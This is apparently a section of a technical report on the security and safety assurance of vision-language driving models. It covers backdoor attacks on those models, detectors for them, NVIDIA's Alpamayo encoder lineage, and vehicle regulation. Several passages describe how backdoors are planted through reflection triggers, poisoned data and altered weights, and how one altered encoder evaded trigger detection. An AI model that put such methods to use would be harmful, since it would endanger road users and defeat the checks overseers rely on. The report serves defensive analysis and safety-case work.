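### Reflections and longer answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, planted a backdoor meant to delay a driving model's answers rather than make them incorrect. The trigger was a faint reflection of an object, such as a car or a bird, in the front camera's image. When the reflection appeared, the model was supposed to begin its answer with a long, irrelevant story or a notice about a software update.

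They fine-tuned two models on DriveLM, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-Adapter, with reflections in 10% of the training images. Success ranged from 0% to 45.8% for Qwen2-VL, depending on the reflected object and the added text, and from 13.4% to 42.9% for LLaMA-Adapter. With 20% of the images poisoned, LLaMA-Adapter reached 70.9% for a bicycle. (The paper prints identical results for the two kinds of added text at every poisoning rate except 10%, so the exact trend needs confirmation.)

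The reflection backdoor was less reliable than the balloon, but it worked across different objects and cameras. It transferred best between similar objects, such as bicycles and motorbikes. In a model trained with reflections in the front camera, a reflection triggered the backdoor in 43.1% of cases when it appeared in the front camera and 37.3% when it appeared in the rear camera. An ordinary reflection might therefore trigger it by accident.

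Liu and colleagues measured the delay in words, not seconds. In one case, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 176.7 words to 228.8. At an assumed 40 words per second, the extra words take 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 metres. But the normal answer already takes 4.4 seconds, or 61 metres, so such a model is too slow to use safely for emergency braking anyway. A planner that stopped waiting after a fixed time would also limit the harm.

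The researchers claim that the models still answer correctly after the added text. This fits LLaMA-Adapter's quality scores, which stayed between 70.6 and 72.2 across all triggers. Qwen2-VL's scores ranged from 25.5 to 72.3, so its backdoor sometimes came with much worse answers.

This backdoor also entered during fine-tuning and did not come from the developers of the original models. The paper does not specify whether the fine-tuning changed any encoder weights, so the backdoor's exact location is unknown.

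None of the three studies shows whether a backdoor in a reused encoder would remain after fine-tuning on driving data. The two driving studies did not start from a backdoored encoder, and Liu and Zhang did not train a driving model.

### Looking for a backdoor in the data

Checking the training data is the most direct approach, but it has to happen before or during the encoder's training. A carmaker that downloads a finished encoder usually cannot see the data.

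Developers who train their own encoder can choose from several methods. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* proposes RoCLIP, which weakens the link between poisoned images and their captions by pairing images and captions differently during training. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes a method that separates safe pairs from risky ones and trains on them differently. The method assumes that an attacker has poisoned at most 0.15% of the data, which would be 600,000 pairs in a set of 400 million, far more than the highest estimate in the table for CLIP.

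It is hard to be certain that any web collection is clean. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which tests a way of removing backdoors from CLIP, added 1,500 poisoned images to a downloaded copy of Conceptual Captions and assumed that the copy was otherwise clean.

Some backdoors use an ordinary feature of the scene as the trigger, so there is no strange pattern to find. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) does this in image classifiers built on CLIP. In its illustration, a classifier labels a duck as a boat because the picture contains a lot of water. The attack changes only the labels of the training images, so an inspector would have to compare each image with its label to detect it.

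### Looking in the weights

A developer who has only the weights can search for a trigger. DECREE, a detector for image encoders, looks for a small pattern that makes the vectors of many different images almost the same. It measures the pattern's size as a fraction of the largest possible size and treats a value below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor. It detected an older attack, BadEncoder, in both encoders that Liu and Zhang tested. It did not flag their own altered CLIP encoder, which had a value of 0.220, almost the same as the original's 0.223. They had trained the encoder to evade this kind of search, as a capable attacker presumably would.

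Wang, Zhang and colleagues report the most extensive detection results in *Assimilation Matters* (December 2025). They tested a detector called AMDET on 3,600 models, half of them with backdoors. They found that in backdoored text networks, a trigger word makes the vectors of all the words in a sentence unusually similar. AMDET searches each model for an input that produces this effect, and the search takes five to six minutes.

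AMDET's average F1 score, which combines the share of backdoors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 89.9%. AMDET missed about 200 of the 1,800 backdoored models and wrongly flagged roughly 150 of the 1,800 clean ones. These error rates are a bigger problem when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 10,000 public models had a backdoor (an invented figure), AMDET would find about 9 of them and also flag more than 800 clean models. All the false alarms were on CLIP and a relative, LongCLIP. AMDET raised none on SigLIP but missed about a fifth of the backdoors there.

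These results are of little direct use for an LVLM because AMDET looks for text triggers in CLIP's text network, which an LVLM does not use. A driving model could pass AMDET's test and still contain an encoder like Liu and Zhang's.

A simpler check is to compare the downloaded file with the original publisher's. This exposes an altered copy, but not a backdoor that was already in the original.

### Looking at behaviour

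Testers can also look for a backdoor by showing the finished model possible triggers, which works whichever part of the model contains the backdoor. The weakest trigger in BadVLMDriver worked on 57% of images. If a tester placed that object in ten different scenes and the results were independent, the chance of missing the backdoor would be 0.43¹⁰, or about 1 in 5,000. But the tester has to guess the object, and a list of objects would miss triggers that are faint patterns or unusual combinations of things.

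Developers can check a model's output without knowing the trigger. Liu and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when an answer is unusually long or starts with irrelevant text, but they did not test this. The rule that a planner never lets advice override a measured obstacle, which guards against misleading signs, would also stop the car from accelerating towards the person with the balloon.

### Have public encoders been backdoored?

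None of these studies shows a deliberate backdoor in a widely used public encoder. The researchers made all the backdoored encoders themselves, by poisoning training data or altering weights. This does not prove that public encoders are clean. AMDET, for instance, compares a suspect model with an official or earlier version that it assumes is clean, so it cannot show whether that version has a backdoor.

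Wang and colleagues found something similar to a backdoor in OpenAI's official CLIP. An artificial input made its text network ignore the rest of the sentence, as a planted trigger would. They call this a natural backdoor feature and attribute it to the general fragility of such networks, not to an attacker. AMDET is designed to distinguish natural features from planted triggers by how the loss changes around the input it has found, since the change is usually smoother and more regular for a planted trigger.

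## NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a driving model built on a borrowed encoder

Alpamayo, from the chip maker NVIDIA, is closer to commercial use than the research systems in the attack and backdoor studies. It is a family of open vision-language-action models that take camera images and produce a path for the car and a short written reason for it. NVIDIA introduced the first model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), published its weights that December, and renamed it Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March and Alpamayo 2 Super in August. Each version starts from one of NVIDIA's Cosmos models.

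### Tracing the encoder

The encoder's origin is clearest for Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's data sheet *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists Cosmos-Reason2 as the base model, and the data sheet *Cosmos-Reason2* lists Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as that model's base. The Qwen team started Qwen3-VL's encoder from SigLIP 2, the family that did best with two of the three language models in the comparison of 70 encoders.

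Alpamayo 1 is harder to trace because NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025) names only "Cosmos-Reason", without a version. The first Cosmos-Reason was based on the older Qwen2.5-VL, but Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, examined the released code and found an encoder and language model based on Qwen3-VL. They warn that Alpamayo 1's weights may therefore differ from those of Cosmos-Reason 1.

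The encoder has 27 transformer blocks, the same number as SigLIP 2's So400m. This is consistent with a SigLIP 2 origin but doesn't prove it, because a network of that shape can also be trained from random weights. *Alpamayo-R1* doesn't confirm the origin either, since it describes the encoder as the base model's own and cites SigLIP and SigLIP 2 only as examples.

The published patch sizes don't quite match the released model. Both papers describe patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and *Alpamayo-R1* merges them into tokens that each cover 28 by 28 pixels. But the released model shrinks every camera frame to 576 by 320 pixels, which divides evenly into 32-pixel squares but not 28-pixel ones, so it probably uses 16-pixel patches. SigLIP 2 comes in both patch sizes, so the patch size doesn't establish where the encoder came from.

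| Link | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's base model | Cosmos-Reason, version unclear (documented) | Cosmos-Reason2 (documented) | Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner (documented) |
| General model behind it | Qwen3-VL (inferred from code) | Qwen3-VL 8B (documented) | Unknown |
| Original encoder | SigLIP 2 (inferred) | SigLIP 2 So400m (documented for Qwen3-VL, inferred for Alpamayo) | Unknown |
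| Change in the encoder's weights since then | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The entries for Alpamayo 2 Super come from NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), which does not name the vision encoder.

The encoder's weights could have changed a lot in later training. Qwen had already trained the encoder much further as part of Qwen3-VL. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA trained Cosmos-Reason on 3.7 million questions about images and video, then fine-tuned the driving model, including the encoder's weights. The driving data for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 came to 80,000 hours and more than a billion images. These figures don't measure how much the weights changed or whether any weakness of SigLIP 2 remained.

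The weights of SigLIP 2, Qwen3-VL and Alpamayo 1.5 are all available, so outsiders could compare the encoders layer by layer. They could then test how often images altered to mislead SigLIP 2 also mislead Alpamayo.

### From the cameras to a path

Alpamayo 1 uses four cameras, two facing forward (one wide-angle, one telephoto) and one facing each side. It receives four frames from each camera, taken 0.1 seconds apart, and the car's positions over the past 1.6 seconds. It has no lidar or radar input.

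The telephoto camera helps with distant objects. A 1.7 m tall pedestrian 50 m away is about 36 pixels tall in the shrunken telephoto image, but only 6 in the wide one. (These figures assume simple lenses with the 30- and 120-degree fields of view that NVIDIA gives.) At 10 m, however, the telephoto view extends less than 3 m to either side, so someone stepping off the kerb may appear only in the other cameras.

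The encoder turns the frames into visual tokens, which enter the language model together with the car's past motion. The language model writes a brief explanation that NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. In one example, the car slows at an all-way stop because two other vehicles are already in the junction.

A separate action module then produces the path. It has 2.3 billion parameters and draws on the language model's stored internal vectors for the images, past motion and explanation. Information about a pedestrian can therefore reach the path even if the explanation omits them. The module starts with random values for acceleration and curvature (how sharply the car turns) at 64 moments over the next 6.4 seconds. It improves them in ten steps:

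$$a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1\,v(a_t, \text{images, past motion, explanation})$$

Here a is the whole set of values, t runs from 0 to 1, and v is the correction the module has learned to predict. During training, NVIDIA mixes random values ε with the values from a human drive, and the target for v is the human values minus ε. If the human driver braked at 3 m/s², written as −3, and the random starting value is 1, the right correction is −4. Ten steps, each adding one tenth of that correction, take the value from 1 to −3.

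Ordinary equations of motion turn these values into positions. If a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) brakes at 3 m/s², it moves 1.4 m in the first tenth of a second and slows to 13.6 m/s.

NVIDIA blocks the action module's errors from changing the language model or encoder during training. The encoder learns about driving from two other tasks, predicting the written explanation and predicting a coded version of the path.

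A later stage of training rewards the model when its explanation matches its path. This makes the explanation more useful for finding faults, but the two can match and both be wrong. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the model still receives this reward for explaining "the road is clear, so continue" and planning a path that continues at full speed. NVIDIA uses other rewards to penalise collisions and explanations that differ from a reference, which discourages such errors in scenes the training covers.

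### What the driving results measure

*Alpamayo-R1* reports open-loop, closed-loop and on-road results. In the open-loop test, a version with 0.5 billion parameters predicted six paths for each difficult recorded scene, and the score was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. Training with written explanations reduced this distance from 0.994 m to 0.868 m. The measure is generous because a car can follow only one path, and the score ignores the other five even if they would hit a pedestrian.

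NVIDIA ran the closed-loop test in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives in three dimensions and redraws the camera images when the car leaves its original path. In 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each, the model left the road 35% less often than a version trained only on paths and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. With only 75 scenarios, the 25% reduction could amount to just a few encounters. The other road users also repeat their recorded movements, so they don't react to the car.

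These percentages probably describe a smaller model than the one NVIDIA released. The data sheet for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats them beside a leftover editing note to update the number once there is a 10-billion-parameter model. The released models' own results appear on their data sheets and in NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page about Alpamayo last updated in August. The AlpaSim score is the average number of kilometres the car drives between events in which it leaves the road or comes too close to another road user.

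| Model | Where NVIDIA gives the result | Open-loop error, m | AlpaSim score, km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | Data sheet | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Data sheet | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | August page | 0.916 | 1.37 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August page | 0.911 | 1.50 |

Alpamayo 1.5 has two sets of results, apparently because NVIDIA changed the test scenes. The August page also lists Alpamayo 1 with its old score of 0.73, which makes version 1.5 look almost twice as good. On the data sheets, where both models were tested on the same number of scenes, the gain is 11%. Alpamayo 2 Super has more than three times as many parameters as 1.5, but its gain is uncertain too, because the two score ranges overlap given their stated margins of 0.10 and 0.13 km.

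NVIDIA also drove a car with the model in city traffic and reports that each decision took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. The test shows that the model can run fast enough on a real road, but it provides little evidence about rare failures, which would take far more driving to measure.

### How much the path depends on the picture

An encoder error affects driving only if the driving model uses the encoder's output. NVIDIA's experiments raise some doubt about how much visual detail its tests require. One alternative camera encoding uses about 41 tokens per image instead of 160 "without major compromises" to the driving results. Another cuts the token count by a factor of up to 20, with results as good or better. A few well-chosen tokens may hold all the information needed for driving, or the tests may seldom depend on the lost detail.

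In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of Alpamayo 1.5 that they could remove. They estimated how much the loss would change without each part of the language model, and how much each kind of input contributed to that effect. For predicting the path, image tokens mattered a great deal in the early and middle layers. In the late layers, the effect was spread over images, text and the car's past motion. Alpamayo evidently uses its images, but the estimates come from 100 ordinary clips and do not show what the car would do if an image were wrong.

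Changing the images while a model drives is a more direct test. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) reports such a test on one model, the 3-billion-parameter Impromptu-VLA, which builds on Qwen2.5-VL. The model receives a single front-camera image and a text prompt with the car's current state and its history over the past three seconds.

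The researchers replaced the image with random noise, removed it, or reduced its detail. They also deleted visual tokens or shuffled them, without retraining the model. The open-loop test measured the distance from the recorded path over three seconds. The closed-loop test placed the car in simulated collision scenarios, with 30 runs of each, and gave a higher safety score for safer driving. These are some of the results:

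| Visual input | Open-loop error, m | Safety score | Runs with a collision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6 |
| Random noise | 0.323 | 1.471 | 73.7 |
| No image | 0.333 | 1.328 | 79.3 |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 | 1.066 | 85.0 |
| 90% of tokens deleted at random | 0.322 | 1.396 | 78.8 |
| Token positions shuffled | 0.317 | 1.310 | 81.4 |
| Large blocks of tokens shuffled | 0.325 | 1.680 | 73.1 |

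Removing the image added only 2 cm to the open-loop error. In the closed-loop test, it lowered the safety score by 15%, and He and colleagues conclude that interactive driving depends more on vision. But the model crashed in three quarters of the runs even with a clear image, so the score had little room to fall. It is also hard to explain why a coarse image did more harm than no image, and why shuffling large blocks of tokens improved the score. He and colleagues suggest that the shuffled scene made the model more cautious. These differences could also be due to chance, since the scores have no margin of error.

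In one run, the car began to slow for a stationary vehicle in its path when the model had the image, but without the image it continued along nearly the same route as in the original recording, where the road had been clear.

Open-loop tests tend to hide this problem because a car's recent motion usually predicts its next few seconds well. For example, a car might travel at a steady speed in 99 of 100 recorded clips and brake at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian in the other. A model that always predicts a steady speed has no error in the 99 clips. In the braking clip, its error is 1.5 m after one second, 6 m after two and 13.5 m after three, an average of 7 m. The model would have hit the pedestrian, but its average error over all 100 clips is only 7 cm.

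Such a model would also seem highly resistant to attack, because nothing in the image changes its path, including an adversarial patch or a misleading sign. Testers therefore need to show that the model responds to what it should before they count a low attack success rate as evidence of safety. They could run the same simulated approach with and without a pedestrian, keeping the car's speed and history identical, and check that the path changes. Repeating this test with SigLIP 2 and with a different encoder would show how much of any failure Alpamayo inherits from its encoder.

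### What runs in production vehicles

As of August 2026, NVIDIA describes the published Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, not as software for cars on sale. A carmaker can use one to label recordings, assess other models, or train a smaller "student" model that runs on the car's computer. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles using student models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Its Alpamayo announcements mention Lucid, JLR and Uber, but NVIDIA treats this as a sign of interest, not confirmed deployment. The road test in the original paper was a research demonstration.

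A student model can learn its teacher's mistakes without containing the teacher's encoder, either by imitating the teacher's paths or by matching its internal vectors. If Alpamayo regularly overlooks pedestrians in dark clothing and a carmaker uses its paths as training targets, the student learns to keep driving in those scenes. Training the student on human drives as well could correct this. A carmaker that checks only which encoder weights are in the car would not notice that the student could have inherited Alpamayo's mistakes.

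What other companies have published reveals little about the encoders in their current vehicles:

- Waymo runs robotaxis with cameras, lidar and radar. Its researchers described EMMA, a model based on Google's Gemini, in 2024. EMMA produces paths from camera images, but it was a research model, and Google has not published the details of Gemini's encoder.
- Li Auto and Tsinghua University presented DriveVLM the same year. It used Qwen-VL, whose encoder started from OpenCLIP weights, and a second version combined it with a conventional driving system. The researchers tried that version in a production car, so a CLIP-type encoder has a documented place in Li Auto's research, though not necessarily in the cars it sells now.
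- Wayve's researchers built SimLingo on InternVL2, an open LVLM, and tested it in CARLA. That does not identify the encoder in Wayve's road vehicles.
- For XPeng, NVIDIA's page establishes only a partnership on its DRIVE vehicle platform, which is separate from Alpamayo and does not reveal the company's driving model or encoder.

### Containing a missed pedestrian

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 50 m ahead. The encoder misses the pedestrian, and the driving model's proposed trajectory keeps the same speed. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 16 m to stop, plus 7 m if detection and brake response take half a second. Another part of the system has to find the pedestrian before the car is 23 m away, which is just under two seconds after the pedestrian steps out.

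Lidar is well suited to this because it measures distance directly and does not depend on captions having taught an encoder to notice small figures. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees vertically, a pedestrian half a metre wide at 50 m reflects roughly 60 of them. Software still has to recognise those reflections as an obstacle, and heavy rain or fog can reduce their number. Lidar also cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so it would not correct an encoder that mistook red for green.

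Radar measures distance and how fast something approaches or recedes, and it works in darkness and fog. But a pedestrian reflects much less of the signal than a car. Someone walking straight across the road can also be hard to separate from the stationary background, because almost all of their speed relative to the car, measured along the radar's line of sight, comes from the car's own motion. If the encoder missed a vehicle braking ahead, radar would be more dependable than if it missed a pedestrian.

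A separate conventional planner computes its own path from a list of objects with their positions and speeds. It would probably stop for the pedestrian if the list came from lidar or from a camera network with a different origin, but it would make the same mistake as the driving model if the list came from the same encoder. Alpamayo 2 Super can pass such a planner a short instruction such as "yield" or "stop" instead of a complete path. This gives the planner more control, but it still needs its own evidence that somebody is on the crossing.

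Rule checks examine the proposed path before the car follows it. The path in this example stays in its lane, keeps to the speed limit and makes no sudden turn, so it passes every rule about shape and speed. Only a rule that compares the path with independently measured obstacles would reject it. The simpler rules catch other mistakes, such as a path that leaves the road or turns through the concrete barrier in the CARLA tests.

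| Safeguard | Missed pedestrian | Red light mistaken for green | Path that leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar with its own obstacle detection | Probably catches it | Catches only a resulting conflict with traffic | Catches it if there is a barrier or kerb |
| Radar | May catch it | May catch approaching traffic | May catch a metal barrier |
| Separate planner using the same encoder | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if it has a map |
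| Separate planner using lidar | Probably catches it | Misses it without another source for the signal | Catches it with a map |
| Rules on lane, speed and turning | Miss it | Miss it | Catch it |

A second sensor helps only if its data can make the car stop. A network trained to produce the path from both camera and lidar data might learn to give the lidar little weight if the cameras were usually enough during training. Its path could then still run through a pedestrian the cameras missed. An obstacle detector that controls the brakes directly avoids this problem, but it has to be accurate, because every false alarm stops the car and could cause a rear-end collision.

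## Vehicle safety rules and the evidence needed for a borrowed encoder

A carmaker can use lidar, a separate planner or more testing to guard against a borrowed encoder's errors. Safety rules determine how much it has to justify these choices to anyone else. The most important new rules are the first global ones for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving while switched on. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted them on 24 June 2026.

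### What is in force at the end of 2026

WP.29 voted twice on the same rules because countries belong to two different agreements. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, unanimously approving the rules as a UN Regulation. Countries in this agreement accept each other's approvals. The US, Canada and China are not parties to it, but they were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement as a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), which doesn't require them to accept each other's approvals.

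The UN Regulation, number 185, is not yet in force. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do so, which would take 13 of the 62, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. (UN News (2026) reported in June that this would take about a month, but the notice is the legal document.)

The GTR does not directly bind carmakers. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country has to start its own process for bringing some or all of the text into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so has to explain why to WP.29 in writing.

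| Instrument | Subject | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Due in force at the end of January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | The same rules under the 1998 agreement | Adopted, but needs national law |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane-keeping | In force |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity | In force |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Approval within the EU | In force |
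| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/SAE 21434 | Safety and security engineering | Published, voluntary |

Carmakers in the EU already have to produce much of the same kind of evidence. The rules published on EUR-Lex require documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime, and set out the manufacturer's safety management system.

The new UN rules apply from Level 3 upward on the usual scale of automation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road in some conditions. The rules don't cover an LVLM that only assists an attentive driver, even if its encoder makes the same mistakes as one in a system they do cover.

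### What the manufacturer has to prove

The manufacturer must submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed wording for the official guidance, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers choose how to define that driver as long as they explain their method.

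The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the company's management system and monitoring after approval. An approval authority would therefore judge an encoder mainly by the manufacturer's argument for it. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it depends heavily on the authority's ability to spot a weak argument.

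On the same page, Switzerland asked which authorities a provision on their competence applies to, and the UK replied that it covers only those that grant approvals. The other countries rely on the granting authority's work, so if that authority overlooks a gap in the evidence for an encoder, vehicles that use the encoder could enter all of their markets.

Manufacturers also need audited safety processes that cover the system's whole life. Auditors can check that a company records which encoder weights are in each car, who decided they were ready, and what tests they passed. They are unlikely to audit the organisation that published the weights, because it has not applied for any approval.

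After approval, the manufacturer must continuously monitor the system's performance, report safety-relevant events, and equip vehicles to store driving data. The European Commission has studied which measurements could give early warning of crashes, using recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

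These measurements can miss errors made by the encoder. If the car measures its distance from a pedestrian using the encoder that missed the pedestrian, it will log an uneventful drive. Monitoring can find such misses only if another sensor or a later review of the recording finds the person. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission has also proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet. This would be useful for an encoder error, which every car with the same weights is likely to share.

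### What the rules say about borrowed parts

Neither NHTSA's list of the draft GTR's contents nor the summary of the GTR in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) mentions pretrained components, training data collected by others, or manipulated scenes. The legal text may still cover them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a paper that two industry associations submitted in December 2025 on a "statement on use of artificial intelligence" in the draft. A rule can also apply to a borrowed encoder without naming it. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), vehicle safety specialist Siddartha Khastgir calls the regulation technology neutral. On that reading, the manufacturer has to prove that the car is safe whether it trained the encoder or downloaded it.

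WP.29 set up a separate group on AI after a proposal from the UK and Germany. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the proposal says that approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI. The group's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists poor documentation and traceability among seven risks that affect a system throughout its life. An encoder whose training data only its publisher has seen is a clear example of this risk. The draft collects risks and illustrative practices but sets no requirements, and the group was still restructuring it in September.

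Three other proposals from October 2026 could affect borrowed encoders, and none is yet a rule:

- Japan wants WP.29 to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the scene to deciding what to do. It is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an error or find its cause after a crash.
- The UK suggests looking at approval of a driving system as a separate unit, so that its supplier could obtain approval once for several types of vehicle. Its paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.
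- The Netherlands proposes an audited management system for AI that covers data, model development, testing and changes.

The Dutch proposal aims to avoid a new approval for every model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Earlier WP.29 guidance is stricter and recommends that AI updates should not significantly change approved functions without renewed certification, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary. The two are compatible only if someone can tell which updates significantly change approved functions. This is hard to know before testing a new encoder, because every later part of the driving model depends on the encoder's output.

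### Hazards without a fault, and deliberate attacks

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design rather than from a broken part. For example, an encoder may miss a distant pedestrian even when it is working as its developers built it. Under the standard, engineers identify the conditions that trigger a dangerous response, such as low sun or dark clothing, and look for dangerous scenes they had not thought of. The image pairs that CLIP confuses are a good place to start looking.

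ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to build a safety claim. It counts a trained model inside the vehicle as an AI element, which probably includes a downloaded encoder. It does not cover the development of AI elements that are outside the vehicle, though developers may use it as a reference where no other guidance exists. A teacher model such as Alpamayo, which runs in a data centre, would seem to be outside its scope, even though a model in the car has learned from the teacher.

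UN Regulation 155, which deals with attacks, requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system that includes risks from its suppliers, and to show that it has assessed and reduced the risks to each type of vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering work in more detail and has provisions for off-the-shelf components. This framework readily covers the risk of an altered file of encoder weights.

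A printed patch beside the road does not fit easily into Regulation 155's definition of cybersecurity, which is protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Someone who puts up a patch has not touched any of those components. The patch does exploit a weakness in the car's software, so one manufacturer could reasonably treat it as an attack. Another might leave it to the engineers working on ISO 21448, who could say that their standard is not meant for deliberate attacks. A safety case therefore needs to name the team responsible for manipulated scenes.

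### The United States and China

The US supported the GTR but has not turned it into national law. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft, including on possible conflicts with existing US safety standards. US law generally relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, so no authority has to accept a safety case before a car goes on sale. In July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including one on safety cases and one on testing methods. None of the titles mentions pretrained components, training data or manipulated scenes, although the chapters might.

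China's industry ministry is drafting mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, with more detailed technical requirements than the GTR, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will also strengthen user training to prevent misuse. Xinhua's account of the ministry's announcement does not cover the origin of a system's components or training data, or manipulated scenes. The standards could eventually give a Chinese authority more specific grounds for rejecting an encoder than a general safety case would.

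### A safety argument for public weights

Suppose a carmaker downloads a SigLIP-type encoder for a driverless shuttle that travels at up to 50 km/h. One claim in its safety case might be that the encoder preserves enough information for the driving model to detect any pedestrian on a crossing within 50 m. Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, recommend starting such a review from the bottom, by judging each piece of evidence and the support for each claim before judging the case as a whole. For this claim, the review might look like this:

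| What the carmaker needs to show | Evidence it can get | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder keeps the necessary detail | Tests on recordings from the shuttle's own cameras | A specification of what the encoder should preserve |
| Its training covered such scenes | The publisher's description of the data | The images and captions |
| It contains no backdoor | A match with the original file, and a search for triggers | Proof that the original is clean |
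| Patches and signs cannot hide a pedestrian | Attacks by the carmaker's own testers | A limit on what other attackers could do |
| The claim remains true after an update | New tests on the new weights | A full account of what changed |

The first difficulty is that the encoder lacks a specification. Its publisher may report how often it matches photographs with the correct class names, but not guarantee that its output will retain information about a pedestrian of a given size. No part of that output is labelled "pedestrian" either.

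The carmaker can write its own specification, for example that a small classifier reading the patch vectors must find every pedestrian who is at least 1.2 m tall, within 50 m and at least half visible. If the classifier succeeds, the patch vectors contain the information needed to find these pedestrians. The driving model may still fail to use it, as LLaVA-1.5 seemed to fail to use information about the weather in DriveBench, so the carmaker also has to test the complete shuttle. If the classifier fails, the fault could be in the classifier itself, so the carmaker would need to try a better one before blaming the encoder.

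OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not its training pairs, so a carmaker cannot count how many show people at night or check them for poisoned captions. Without the data, it can still measure how often the encoder misses people at night, but it has less to guide it on what other failures to test for. Training a new encoder would give the carmaker control of the data, though nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of web images by hand. With a popular public encoder, the carmaker can also use as evidence the failures that outsiders have spent years publishing.

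Because a backdoor can evade detectors, the carmaker can reasonably claim only that its tests found none.

Updates are easier to control than the other gaps, since a downloaded file doesn't change by itself. But when a supplier delivers a complete perception system and later replaces its encoder, test results for the old weights are weak evidence about the new ones. The FARE encoder, for example, stayed close to CLIP on ordinary photographs but became much worse at classifying satellite images. A supplier could call such a change minor, judging by its own photographs. The carmaker needs a contract that requires notice of any new weights, and it has to repeat the tests on its own camera images.

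### What 3,000 scenes can support

Suppose the carmaker tests the shuttle on 3,000 independent scenes with a pedestrian on a crossing, and it detects every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test with n = 3,000 produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. The test cannot show whether the true rate is far lower.

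A bound of 0.1% sounds strict until it is applied to a fleet. Assume that 1,000 shuttles each meet 20 pedestrians like these a day, or 20,000 in total:

| Independent scenes without a failure | 95% upper bound | Missed pedestrians a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.02 (one every 50 days) |

A single failure in the 3,000 scenes would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If the carmaker then fixes the error, it needs to test the system on new scenes before claiming 0.1% again, because it has adjusted the system to pass the original ones.

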